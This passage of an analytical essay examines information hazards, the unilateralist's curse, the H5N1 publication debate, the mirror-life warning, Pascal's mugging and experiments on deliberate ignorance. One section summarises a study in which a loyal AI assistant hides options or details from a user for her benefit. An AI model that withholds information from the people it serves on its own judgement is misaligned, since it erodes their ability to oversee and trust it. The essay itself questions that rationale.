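In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski still argues for updatelessness but admits that it has a drawback. Someone can apply causal or evidential decision theory knowing only her present beliefs and options, but an updateless theory also requires a prior, and it is unclear what a real person's prior is or how much mathematics it should include. He also tentatively suggests that an agent may reasonably refuse to pay the mugger if she wants money in the real world and not in the world where the coin landed tails. On this view, how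 the coin landed partly determines what she cares about. She would always update if she treated every fact this way, and never if she were already certain what she cared about.

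## Facts that become dangerous when they spread

An updateless agent can decide in advance how she will respond to a fact, but not how other people will respond if they learn it.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) counts true information that could cause harm as a hazard even if it only might spread. A poison recipe in a locked drawer is therefore already a hazard if a burglar could find it. The definition is broad enough to cover both spoiled film endings and nuclear war, and it leaves open whether to keep the information secret. The paper catalogues the harms but does not try to weigh them against the benefits.

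Five of his categories matter most for catastrophes:

| Hazard | What causes the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | specific details | the genetic sequence of a lethal germ |
| Idea hazard | a general idea, even without details | the idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb |
| Attention hazard | a reminder that some public information is important | experts announce which kind of attack worries them most |
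| Signaling hazard | what speaking reveals about the speaker | able scientists avoid a serious risk because cranks also write about it |
| Knowing-too-much hazard | other people's dislike or fear of those who know | two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife were later executed |

An idea can be dangerous even without the data, because it can show that an effort is worth making. Suppose a new weapon would cost a government 10 to develop and be worth 50 if it worked. A government that puts the chance of success at 10 per cent will not try, because 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5. If another country then shows that such a weapon is possible, the first government may raise its estimate to 60 per cent, and trying is now worth 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20. Good's theorem holds for this government too, since the news makes it better off, but its future victims are worse off as a result.

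### Warnings that show where to look

Anyone who warns that a fact is dangerous also tells potential attackers that it is worth studying. Bostrom points out that an attacker has countless methods to choose from, so a careful account of society's worst weaknesses saves him a long search. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 published findings would serve his purpose. If he picks one at random, he has a 0.5 per cent chance of picking a useful one. If experts publish a list of the ten findings that worry them most, and all five are on it, picking from the list raises his chance to 50 per cent, even though every finding on it was already published.

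Secrecy can have the same effect if people notice it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. LessWrong's ban later publicized Roko's basilisk in the same way. An attacker who notices a removed passage can guess that it was valuable, just as buyers can guess why a seller won't show his certificate.

When editors remove the methods from a paper, how much a reader learns from the gap depends on their policy. Suppose one paper in a hundred is dangerous. If editors remove the methods only from dangerous papers, every gap marks a real danger. If they also remove the methods from nine harmless papers for each dangerous one, a gap means only a 10 per cent chance of danger, but honest researchers lose the methods of ten papers in every hundred. Bostrom also mentions the option of putting less effort into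 discovering certain things. That leaves no gap to notice, but it also leaves defenders ignorant.

### Whose interests does silence serve?

The researcher Jessica Taylor argues that talk of information hazards mostly reflects conflicting interests. By Good's theorem, an agent who chooses alone should not expect to lose by learning more. So when information does harm, she reasons, the most likely explanation is that someone is using it against someone else. She finds that 21 of the 33 types of hazard she reviews from Bostrom involve, or may involve, opponents or people with different aims. Most of the other 12 depend on human psychology, such as disappointment or temptation. She admits that counting examples proves little, since Bostrom may not have chosen a representative set.

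Taylor's argument is most persuasive when one person withholds a fact from another and claims it is for their own good. The person withholding it chose to learn it himself, and Taylor has rarely, if ever, heard of such people regretting that they did, so he is applying a different standard to others. Cult leaders often tell their followers that they are not ready for certain knowledge, which keeps from them the information they would need to judge the leaders. Taylor advises anyone who hears that a fact is too dangerous to share to ask who loses by its concealment, and to consider that it may be them if they can't tell. Bostrom has a similar worry about governments, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that officials whose power comes from access to secrets will naturally see publication as a threat to national security.

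Part of Taylor's result comes from Bostrom's broad definition, which counts anything an enemy might learn. One of her readers objected that such facts are already called "secrets", and that the interesting cases are those where knowledge harms the person or group that has it. A conflict of interest also doesn't show that the person keeping quiet is selfish. An editor who withholds the details of a deadly germ may share the interests of nearly all her readers but be unable to publish the details without also reaching the few who would misuse them.

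Information can also harm people who have no conflict with each other. In Taylor's own example, two friends want to meet but cannot contact each other. They know of only one café, so they both go there. But if each sees an advertisement for another, equally good café, they may choose differently and meet only half the time. She considers the example fragile because if the new café were clearly better or clearly worse, both friends would know which one to choose.

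Bostrom gives a more robust example. Hundreds of fans driving to a music festival reach a junction with vandalized signs. Each has a vague memory of the way, with a 2/3 chance of being correct. If the first two drivers turn right, the third should follow them even if he remembers that the festival is to the left, because two drivers' memories outweigh his own. Everyone behind him does the same. One time in nine, the first two drivers are both wrong, so everyone who follows them gets lost and the organizers cancel the festival. In thick fog, each driver would have to rely on his own memory. About two thirds would arrive, the festival would begin, and the rest could follow the sound of the music. Seeing one another harms the drivers, though they could avoid this by agreeing to ignore the cars ahead.

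### When a loyal assistant should hide something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) models an AI assistant and a person who want exactly the same outcome. Only the person knows her preferences, and each may see things that the other cannot. The assistant *interferes* if it chooses an action that gives her less information than another available action with the same practical effects.

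Suppose a user asks her computer's assistant which versions of a program are available. There are five, but only one works with her other software. The assistant can identify that version but can't send her a message. It can only remove versions from the list. If it shows all five, she has to guess, with a one in five chance of choosing the right one. If it removes the four that won't work, she is certain to choose correctly. The assistant therefore helps her most by hiding available versions, even though she makes no mistakes in reasoning and they share a goal.

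This need not contradict Good's theorem, because she can learn more from the short list than from the full one. If she knows that the assistant removes only versions that won't work, she can see at once which version does. Emmons and colleagues prove that she and the assistant can always do as well as possible without interference, if one judges interference by the assistant's whole policy rather than by each act. They also prove that the assistant never has to hide anything, even in a single act, if it knows nothing that she doesn't or can send her unlimited messages without any drawback. Real messages, however, take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

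These proofs assume that she plays her part as well as possible. If she instead picks whatever she likes best at the moment, the assistant may have reason to disguise her options so that her choice reveals a preference it needs to know. If the two can communicate freely in both directions, the assistant no longer has this reason either.

The assistant may also hide details because the person it is helping makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary tells her only which setting is better. In a standard model of human error, she chooses the better setting with probability eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ), where d is the difference in value she expects.

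1. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, on average. She chooses it 98.2 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.982 × 4 = 3.93.
2. With the manual, she chooses the better setting 73.1 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7. On average this is worth 3.86.

The summary is slightly better because the manual makes some of her choices less clear-cut. But the claim that someone would only misuse the facts is also the excuse Taylor distrusts most. A person whose adviser withholds things for her own good can ask why he doesn't tell her what he knows. In this model, if he can talk to her freely and shares her goals, he has little reason to withhold anything except that she makes mistakes.

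### One optimist is enough

People with the same goal may still disagree about whether a fact is safe to publish. If any of them can publish it alone, the person most optimistic about its safety decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose five researchers each discover the same dangerous fact. All of them care only about the common good, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the fact safe and publishing it. The probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With twenty researchers, that chance rises to 88 per cent. In general, if N researchers each make this mistake with probability p, the probability of publication is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

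None of them has to be reckless, and the group's average judgement may be excellent. The calculation depends on whether they make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty analysis, they would make the same mistakes at the same time, and the fact would get out in only 10 per cent of cases.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a chain reaction in uranium might cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether speaking out was a mistake.

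"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a *principle of conformity*, under which people acting for the common good reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse. One way to follow it is to discuss the decision first. But researchers who make the same discovery may not know about each other, and may still disagree after talking. And discussing whether to share a fact also involves sharing it.

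Another way is for each researcher to consider what it would mean if her decision made the difference. Suppose the fact is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each researcher judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. One who judges it safe is 90 per cent confident on her own evidence. But if the others publish whenever they think a fact is safe, her decision matters only when all four of them think it is dangerous. In that case, the probability that it is safe is

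(0.9 × 0.1⁴) / (0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁴) = 0.0014

or about one in 700. She should therefore keep quiet, even if she cannot contact them. However, if all five reason this way, nobody ever publishes anything, and the others' silence is no longer evidence of danger.

Bostrom and colleagues avoid this all-or-nothing result by giving each person a numerical estimate of how good publication would be. Everyone can then require a higher estimate before publishing. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person who decides alone should publish on any estimate above 0. The threshold for each person rises to 0.54 when there are two people and to 1 when there are four. To set it correctly, each person needs to know roughly how many others there are and how they are deciding.

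The researchers could also defer to a group decision. If three of the five have to agree before anyone publishes, a dangerous fact gets out in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But if all five have to agree, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging a safe fact dangerous, at least one of them will block a safe fact in 41 per cent of cases. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as another form of the curse, and suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be examples.

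Conformity does harm when the group is wrong and the person who disagrees is right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. Their model assumes that errors are independent, but members of a group that has excluded critics or shares a prejudice are likely to make the same error. A lone dissenter may then be the only person who can correct it.

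### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee that advises the government, reviewed two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Both reported that the virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals.

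On 20 December 2011, the National Institutes of Health announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board's members gave their reasons on 31 January 2012, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought full publication could do more harm than good, but they still wanted the basic result published so that countries could prepare for such a virus arising naturally. Their recommendation was unanimous, and they called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

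In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. A group that the World Health Organization convened on 16 and 17 February concluded that this was not viable for these papers. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to everyone who needed them while keeping them from everyone else. The methods were also familiar enough for knowledgeable scientists to work out what was missing. The group preferred to publish the papers in full, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

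The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision, but warned against adding information that would make misuse easier.

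The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse of the research in the near term. They expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and was unlikely to bring benefits soon. They also worried that too much attention to these findings might distract officials from more important changes in the wild virus.

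The board said in a statement quoted by MDedge that new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". On 20 April, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced that full publication could go ahead (Medical Xpress, 2012).

The reversal was reasonable if the revised papers were less useful to an attacker. Restricting the details had also become less attractive, because by March everyone knew that the result was possible and the World Health Organization's group had found no workable way to do it. The 12 to 6 vote shows that well-informed people can read the same paper and disagree about how dangerous it is, which is a condition for the unilateralist's curse. The board concluded that institutions should deal with such risks early in a project, because the discovery has already been made by the time a paper is ready to publish.

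### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about *mirror bacteria*, synthetic organisms that nobody could yet make, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) called for broad discussion of what to do next. The New York Times (2024) reported that the scientists wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism, and that a 299-page technical report on the risks accompanied the warning.

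Mark Davis, one of the scientists, told Stanford University (2024) that the technology was still far off, but that "by thinking about it now, we can prevent that future completely". Two of his co-authors have since made the case to a wider audience in Think Global Health. They estimate that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and say that some of the scientists who signed the warning had spent years working towards the technology themselves.

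That last fact is a strong reason for having published the warning. The people most likely to create the danger were well-meaning scientists who did not know about it, and silence would have left each laboratory to judge the risk alone. A private warning could have reached the laboratories already known to be interested, but not those that might start the work later. The bird flu board had to worry about methods that someone could copy immediately, but an attacker who read the mirror-life warning would have to wait at least ten years for the technology. Governments and funders could use that time to restrict the research.

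Still, the warning alerted future attackers to the possibility that mirror bacteria might be worth building, and nobody can undo that. Whether the warning was worth that risk depends on what laboratories and governments do before the technology arrives. Nobody expected mirror bacteria for at least a decade, so their absence so far is not evidence that the warning has worked.

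## Weighing the value of learning a fact against its risk

The bird flu board and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had to decide what to do with facts they already knew. Someone who has not yet learned a fact can also leave it alone. To choose well, she has to set what she would gain by knowing it against the harm that could follow. She should learn the fact if

G > R + M + L

- G is what she expects to gain from better choices, if she uses the fact well and nobody reacts.
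- R is what she expects to lose because other people react to her knowing the fact, or foresee that she will learn it.
- M is what she expects to lose through her own misuse of it, such as overreacting or giving in to temptation.
- L is the harm she expects from a leak. It is the probability that the fact leaks, times the increase in the probability of a catastrophe if it does, times the loss in a catastrophe.

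She can estimate G from her own probabilities and utilities, as the hiker did for the water test, and she can estimate M roughly from her past mistakes. R is harder to estimate because it depends on what other people believe about her. The duopoly owner, for example, could not estimate R without knowing whether her rival expected her to look.

L depends partly on how careful she is with secrets, which she may know. It also depends on what the strangers who hear a leaked fact want, what they already know, and whether they would believe it. If everyone likely to misuse the fact already has it, a leak adds no further risk.

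A policy chosen in advance can reduce R and M, but not the harm that strangers can do once they have the fact.

### A fact worth 5 units

Suppose that a fact is worth 5 units to the person who learns it, and that R and M are zero. The fact has a 0.01 chance of leaking through her, and a leak would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Learning the fact therefore raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1 million units, the expected harm is 1 and she should learn the fact, but at a loss of 10 million the expected harm is 10 and she should not. The expected harm equals the fact's value when the loss is 5 million.

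The other two terms, R and M, lower that figure. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival finds out what she knows and she loses 4 units as a result, and a 10 per cent chance that she misuses the fact and loses 10. Then R is 0.8 and M is 1, which leaves 3.2 of the original 5 units. She should therefore refuse to learn the fact if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than 3.2 million units.

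She is unlikely to know any of the numbers in L to within a factor of ten. This table shows the expected harm for different guesses, keeping the effect of a leak at 1 in 10,000:

| Chance of a leak | Loss of 1 million | Loss of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

With R and M at zero again, she should learn the fact in three of the six cases and refuse it in the other three. Choosing a middle figure for the chance of a leak doesn't settle whether she should learn it either. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, its average is 0.0505, about five times the middle figure of 0.01. At a loss of 1 million, the expected harm is then 5.05, just enough to make her refuse.

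The answer also depends on whose losses she counts. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 10 million in losses, only a thousandth of which would fall on her. The expected harm to her is then 0.01, so if she cares about nobody else, she will learn the fact and put other people at risk.

The effect of a leak is easy to underestimate when the leaked fact is only part of a secret. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a number locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells a thief nothing about the number, so a standard calculation gives those digits no value. But they reduce the combinations he has to try from about a trillion to about a million. Someone who considers only what a leaked fact reveals by itself could therefore count the harm of leaking half the combination as zero.

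### Learning later

A person who declines to learn something today can usually learn it next year, but once she has learned it, she cannot reliably forget it. People sometimes forget unwelcome facts, as Golman and colleagues note, but forgetting a fact does not undo any leak that has already happened.

Suppose the fact is still worth 5 and has the same one-in-a-million risk of leaking. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1 million and a 30 per cent chance that it would cause a loss of 10 million, and she expects to find out which within a year. If she learns the fact now, the expected harm is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so she gains 5 − 3.7 = 1.3 on average. If she waits, she will learn it only if the loss turns out to be the smaller one, so she gains 0.7 × (5 − 1) = 2.8 on average. Waiting is better, even though learning the fact now is better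 than never learning it.

Waiting is less worthwhile if the fact loses value in the meantime. If it will be worth only v in a year, waiting yields 0.7 × (v − 1), which is more than 1.3 when v is above about 2.9. She should therefore wait if the fact will keep at least three fifths of its value, and learn it now if it will soon be almost useless. If she does not expect to find out anything more about the danger, she gains nothing by waiting.

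Delay may also harm others. Someone with HIV who puts off a test misses treatment that would prolong her life, and she may infect people whom her treatment would have protected.

### Judging a fact without learning it

To estimate L, she has to learn something about the fact, which may also be dangerous. For example, a reviewer judging whether a paper on a germ would help an attacker has to work out how an attacker would use it. She could first check whether working that out is safe, but that check also requires information, and so on without end. An updateless agent faces a similar regress when she chooses which facts to act on.

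The regress does little harm if each step is much safer than the one before. Suppose that checking whether a fact is dangerous carries a tenth of the fact's own risk, that checking whether the check is safe carries a tenth of that, and so on. All the checks together then add only about 11 per cent to the risk. In many cases a title and the author's name are enough to judge whether a fact is dangerous. The regress is a serious problem when nobody can judge the danger without more or less learning the fact.

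One way to stop inquiring is to set a limit beforehand. In a model by Halpern and colleagues, an agent has to guess which of two possibilities is true and loses a little utility for each signal she reads. After a certain number of signals, another would improve her guess too little to make up for that loss. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each report about it is right 70 per cent of the time, and a correct verdict is worth 1. She loses 0.02 for each report she reads, because the report may itself reveal part of the fact. If she follows the majority, three reports make her right 78 per cent of the time, five 84 per cent, and seven 87 per cent. Going from five to seven raises the expected value of her verdict by 0.037, but she loses 0.04 by reading the two extra reports, so she should stop at five.

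She will still be wrong about one time in six. Stopping early also gives great weight to the evidence that comes first. Halpern and colleagues show that two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can read the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one becomes confident enough to stop before the other. Two reviewers with the same limit might therefore disagree about whether a fact is safe, even though neither has reasoned badly.

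A reader can judge facts by category without looking at each one. Suppose an archive has 100 files on poisons, each worth 5 units to her. One of them would do an expected harm of 1,000 units, and she cannot tell which. Reading them all would gain her 500 units and do an expected harm of 1,000, so she does better to refuse the whole category, although she gives up 495 units of harmless knowledge. She would give up less by refusing a narrower category, such as poisons that have no antidote, but somebody has to know a good deal about poisons to define that category.

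She could also ask someone less exposed to look first. In the example of the uncertain loss, suppose a colleague can read the fact and immediately tell her whether a leak would risk 1 million or 10 million. She then reads it only if the risk is 1 million. This is worth 2.8 to her, the same as waiting, but without the delay. However, the colleague might leak the fact too. If his chance of leaking it is 0.001, the value falls by 0.37 on average to 2.43, which is still more than the 1.3 she gets from reading the fact unscreened. If he is as likely to leak it as she is, the value falls by 3.7, which makes the arrangement worse than leaving the fact alone. He is worth asking only if his chance of leaking it is below about 0.004 and she can trust both his judgement and his motives.

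This last method seems best when a suitable person exists, because it is the only one of the three that takes the content of the fact into account. Dangerous facts are often technical, though, and people with the expertise to judge them can usually also use them.

### False alarms

Anyone who wants to hide a fact can exploit people's caution about harmful information. A company that does not want people to read an inspector's report can claim that the report would help terrorists, and a careful reader may then decide not to read it.

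Suppose a report is worth 5 to her, and reading it would do an expected harm of 1,000 if the company's warning is true. She should obey any warning with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being true. If one warning in 21 is honest, the expected harm of ignoring one is about 48, so she obeys them all, and for every dangerous report she avoids, 20 liars get what they want. Their success will attract more liars. Once only one warning in 200 is honest, she does no better by obeying warnings than by ignoring them, so even the honest ones no longer help her.

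The weakness is that a company loses nothing by giving a false warning. A penalty can change that if somebody checks. If hiding a report is worth 50 to a company and inspectors examine one warning in ten, a fine above 500 for false warnings would make the expected fine exceed the gain from lying. A trusted outsider can also read the report first to check the warning. A company that refuses to let anyone read it invites suspicion, as a seller does by hiding a certificate from buyers, but an honest company might also refuse because each new reader could leak the secret.

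Jessica Taylor's advice to ask who loses when information is concealed takes less effort to follow, but the answer only reveals a motive. A company that would be embarrassed by a report may still be right that the report is dangerous.

### Pascal's mugging

A liar whom nobody believes can still make his warning work by claiming a bigger disaster, which takes him no more effort. In the last example, a reader who gave the warning a one in a trillion chance of being true should still obey it if the harm described were above 5 trillion units.

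Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom later turned it into a story. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth 1 unit, and promises to use magical powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange. Pascal values each day at 1 unit and thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the stranger will deliver. The offer has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 units, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky worried that tiny differences between such probabilities would dominate the actions of an AI system that calculated them instead of dismissing them.

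One defence against the mugger is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), Pascal gives a promise of x days a probability of 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so his expected gain is less than a millionth of a day however many days the mugger offers. The mugger replies that his associates are silently promising the same reward, and that their number doubles with every day he offers. Pascal can lower his probabilities again, but he admits that his only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet.

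Hiller and Hasan prefer to reply that for every remote chance of a huge reward if Pascal pays, there is an equally remote chance of the same reward if he refuses. The mugger draws attention only to the first. His request is also evidence that he lacks the powers he claims, since someone who had them would probably not need a wallet. If a magician is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary crook to ask for one, the request divides the odds that the mugger is a magician rather than a crook by a thousand.

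Applied to warnings, this means asking for a reason to think that learning the fact is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. Bostrom's germ sequence passes that test, but a stranger's talk of magic does not. The weakness is that a warning can be dismissed this way only if the chances of causing and preventing a catastrophe cancel almost exactly, which was also the weak point of the rival-machines reply to Roko. Hiller and Hasan accept that if they did not cancel, Pascal might have to pay the mugger.

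In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend suggests that Pascal could instead allow for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Whichever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose also that each mugger's offer seems to Pascal to be worth 1.5 times his wallet. If he guesses the higher chance, the offer is really worth 0.75 times his wallet, and he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to promise ten thousand times as much for the offer to seem equally good, so it is really worth about 7,500 times his wallet. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers who seem least honest to him. Russell concludes that allowing for errors changes how large an offer has to be, but that a large enough offer is still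 worth accepting.

A simpler defence is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, the person deciding whether to learn the fact worth 5 units could disregard the leak. But if 10,000 people did the same with different facts, they would together create about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. What a cutoff excludes also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he has a negligible chance of knocking Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second, yet Pascal is wise to step back.

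Kaczmarek's unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* proposes ignoring possibilities that are outlandish, but not those that are merely improbable. He compares a man who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Both outcomes are extremely improbable, but magic would contradict what we know about the world and snow would not. Kaczmarek would therefore ignore the first offer and take the second. A leaked fact that leads to an epidemic is like the snow in this respect, so the rule would not let people ignore such dangers.

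It would not stop a liar with a realistic story either. Kaczmarek admits that the warlord may be lying. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* needs no magic, because he draws on research into threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential. Someone who wanted to suppress a fact could do the same.

The remaining option is to limit how much any loss can count. If no catastrophe counted for more than 4 million units, the expected harm in the first example could never exceed 4, and she would always learn the fact. Exaggerating a threat beyond the limit would not help a mugger. But she would have to treat a catastrophe a thousand times worse than the limit as if it were only as bad as the limit.

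Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of resolving the paradox has a serious drawback. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives you a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

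1. Someone who takes every trade is *reckless*. She will give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one.
2. Someone who stops at some point is *timid*. She turns down an enormous increase in the reward because its probability is very slightly lower.
3. The only other possibility is to hold that each trade is an improvement but that the last ticket is no better than the first. She must then deny that if A is better than B, and B than C, A is better than C.

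The same argument applies to losses. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering, or refuse nearly any useful fact, to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more suffering. A limit on value makes a person timid. Beckstead and Thomas are particularly sceptical of a limit on how bad things can be, since further years of suffering do not seem to matter less and less. They add that under timid theories, which act is best can depend on events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can affect.

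Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some of these objections miss the more plausible moderate views, and that the rest count against fanatics too. Even if he is right, a moderate needs some other way to recognize a false warning about an ordinary danger, and the penalties and trusted readers already described seem more useful for that than a theory of tiny probabilities.

### How people decide

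Few people do calculations like these, but many choose not to know things. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues observe in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that in standard economic models, a person has no reason to avoid information if she can look at it in private, at no cost, and process it perfectly.

Golman and colleagues count a choice as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. This excludes most everyday ignorance, as well as people who are merely busy or short of money. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never went back for the result, and 23 per cent of these said they were afraid of it. So only about 4 per cent of everyone tested both stayed away and admitted being afraid. Fear may have kept more people away, since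 people do not always know or admit their reasons.

Experiments can better separate the motives for avoiding information. Eil and Rao had people take an intelligence test or have others rate their looks, then privately gave them a hint about their results. People who got disappointing hints were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to see it. Because the feedback was private, they were probably not avoiding it to influence other people.

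Brock and Balloun played recorded speeches through static that listeners could briefly clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more during a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than during one that affirmed it, and non-smokers did the opposite. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors were more likely to log in to their accounts several times over a weekend after the market had risen. Because the market was closed, they could learn nothing new from the later logins, so they were presumably logging in again for pleasure.

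Strategy can be just as strong a motive as dread for avoiding information, as it was in Poulsen and Roos's bargaining experiment. The two motives can also be hard to tell apart, since people who avoid a herpes result may dread it or may not want to have to tell a partner. Dana, Weber and Kuang call the freedom such ignorance gives "moral wiggle room", because people find it easier to act selfishly when they don't know whom they will hurt.

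Even people who look at the facts may interpret them in ways that protect themselves. Babcock and colleagues had pairs read the same case file and negotiate a settlement to the lawsuit, and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's decision. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the file made more biased predictions than those who learned it afterwards. They also failed to settle more often, which cost both sides money. In terms of the rule, they lost through M, even though they had a financial reason to read the file fairly.

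These experiments measured what people do when a fact threatens their own comfort, income or self-image. In those situations, their motives are often emotional unless someone else is watching. None of the experiments tested how people weigh their own curiosity against harm to strangers.
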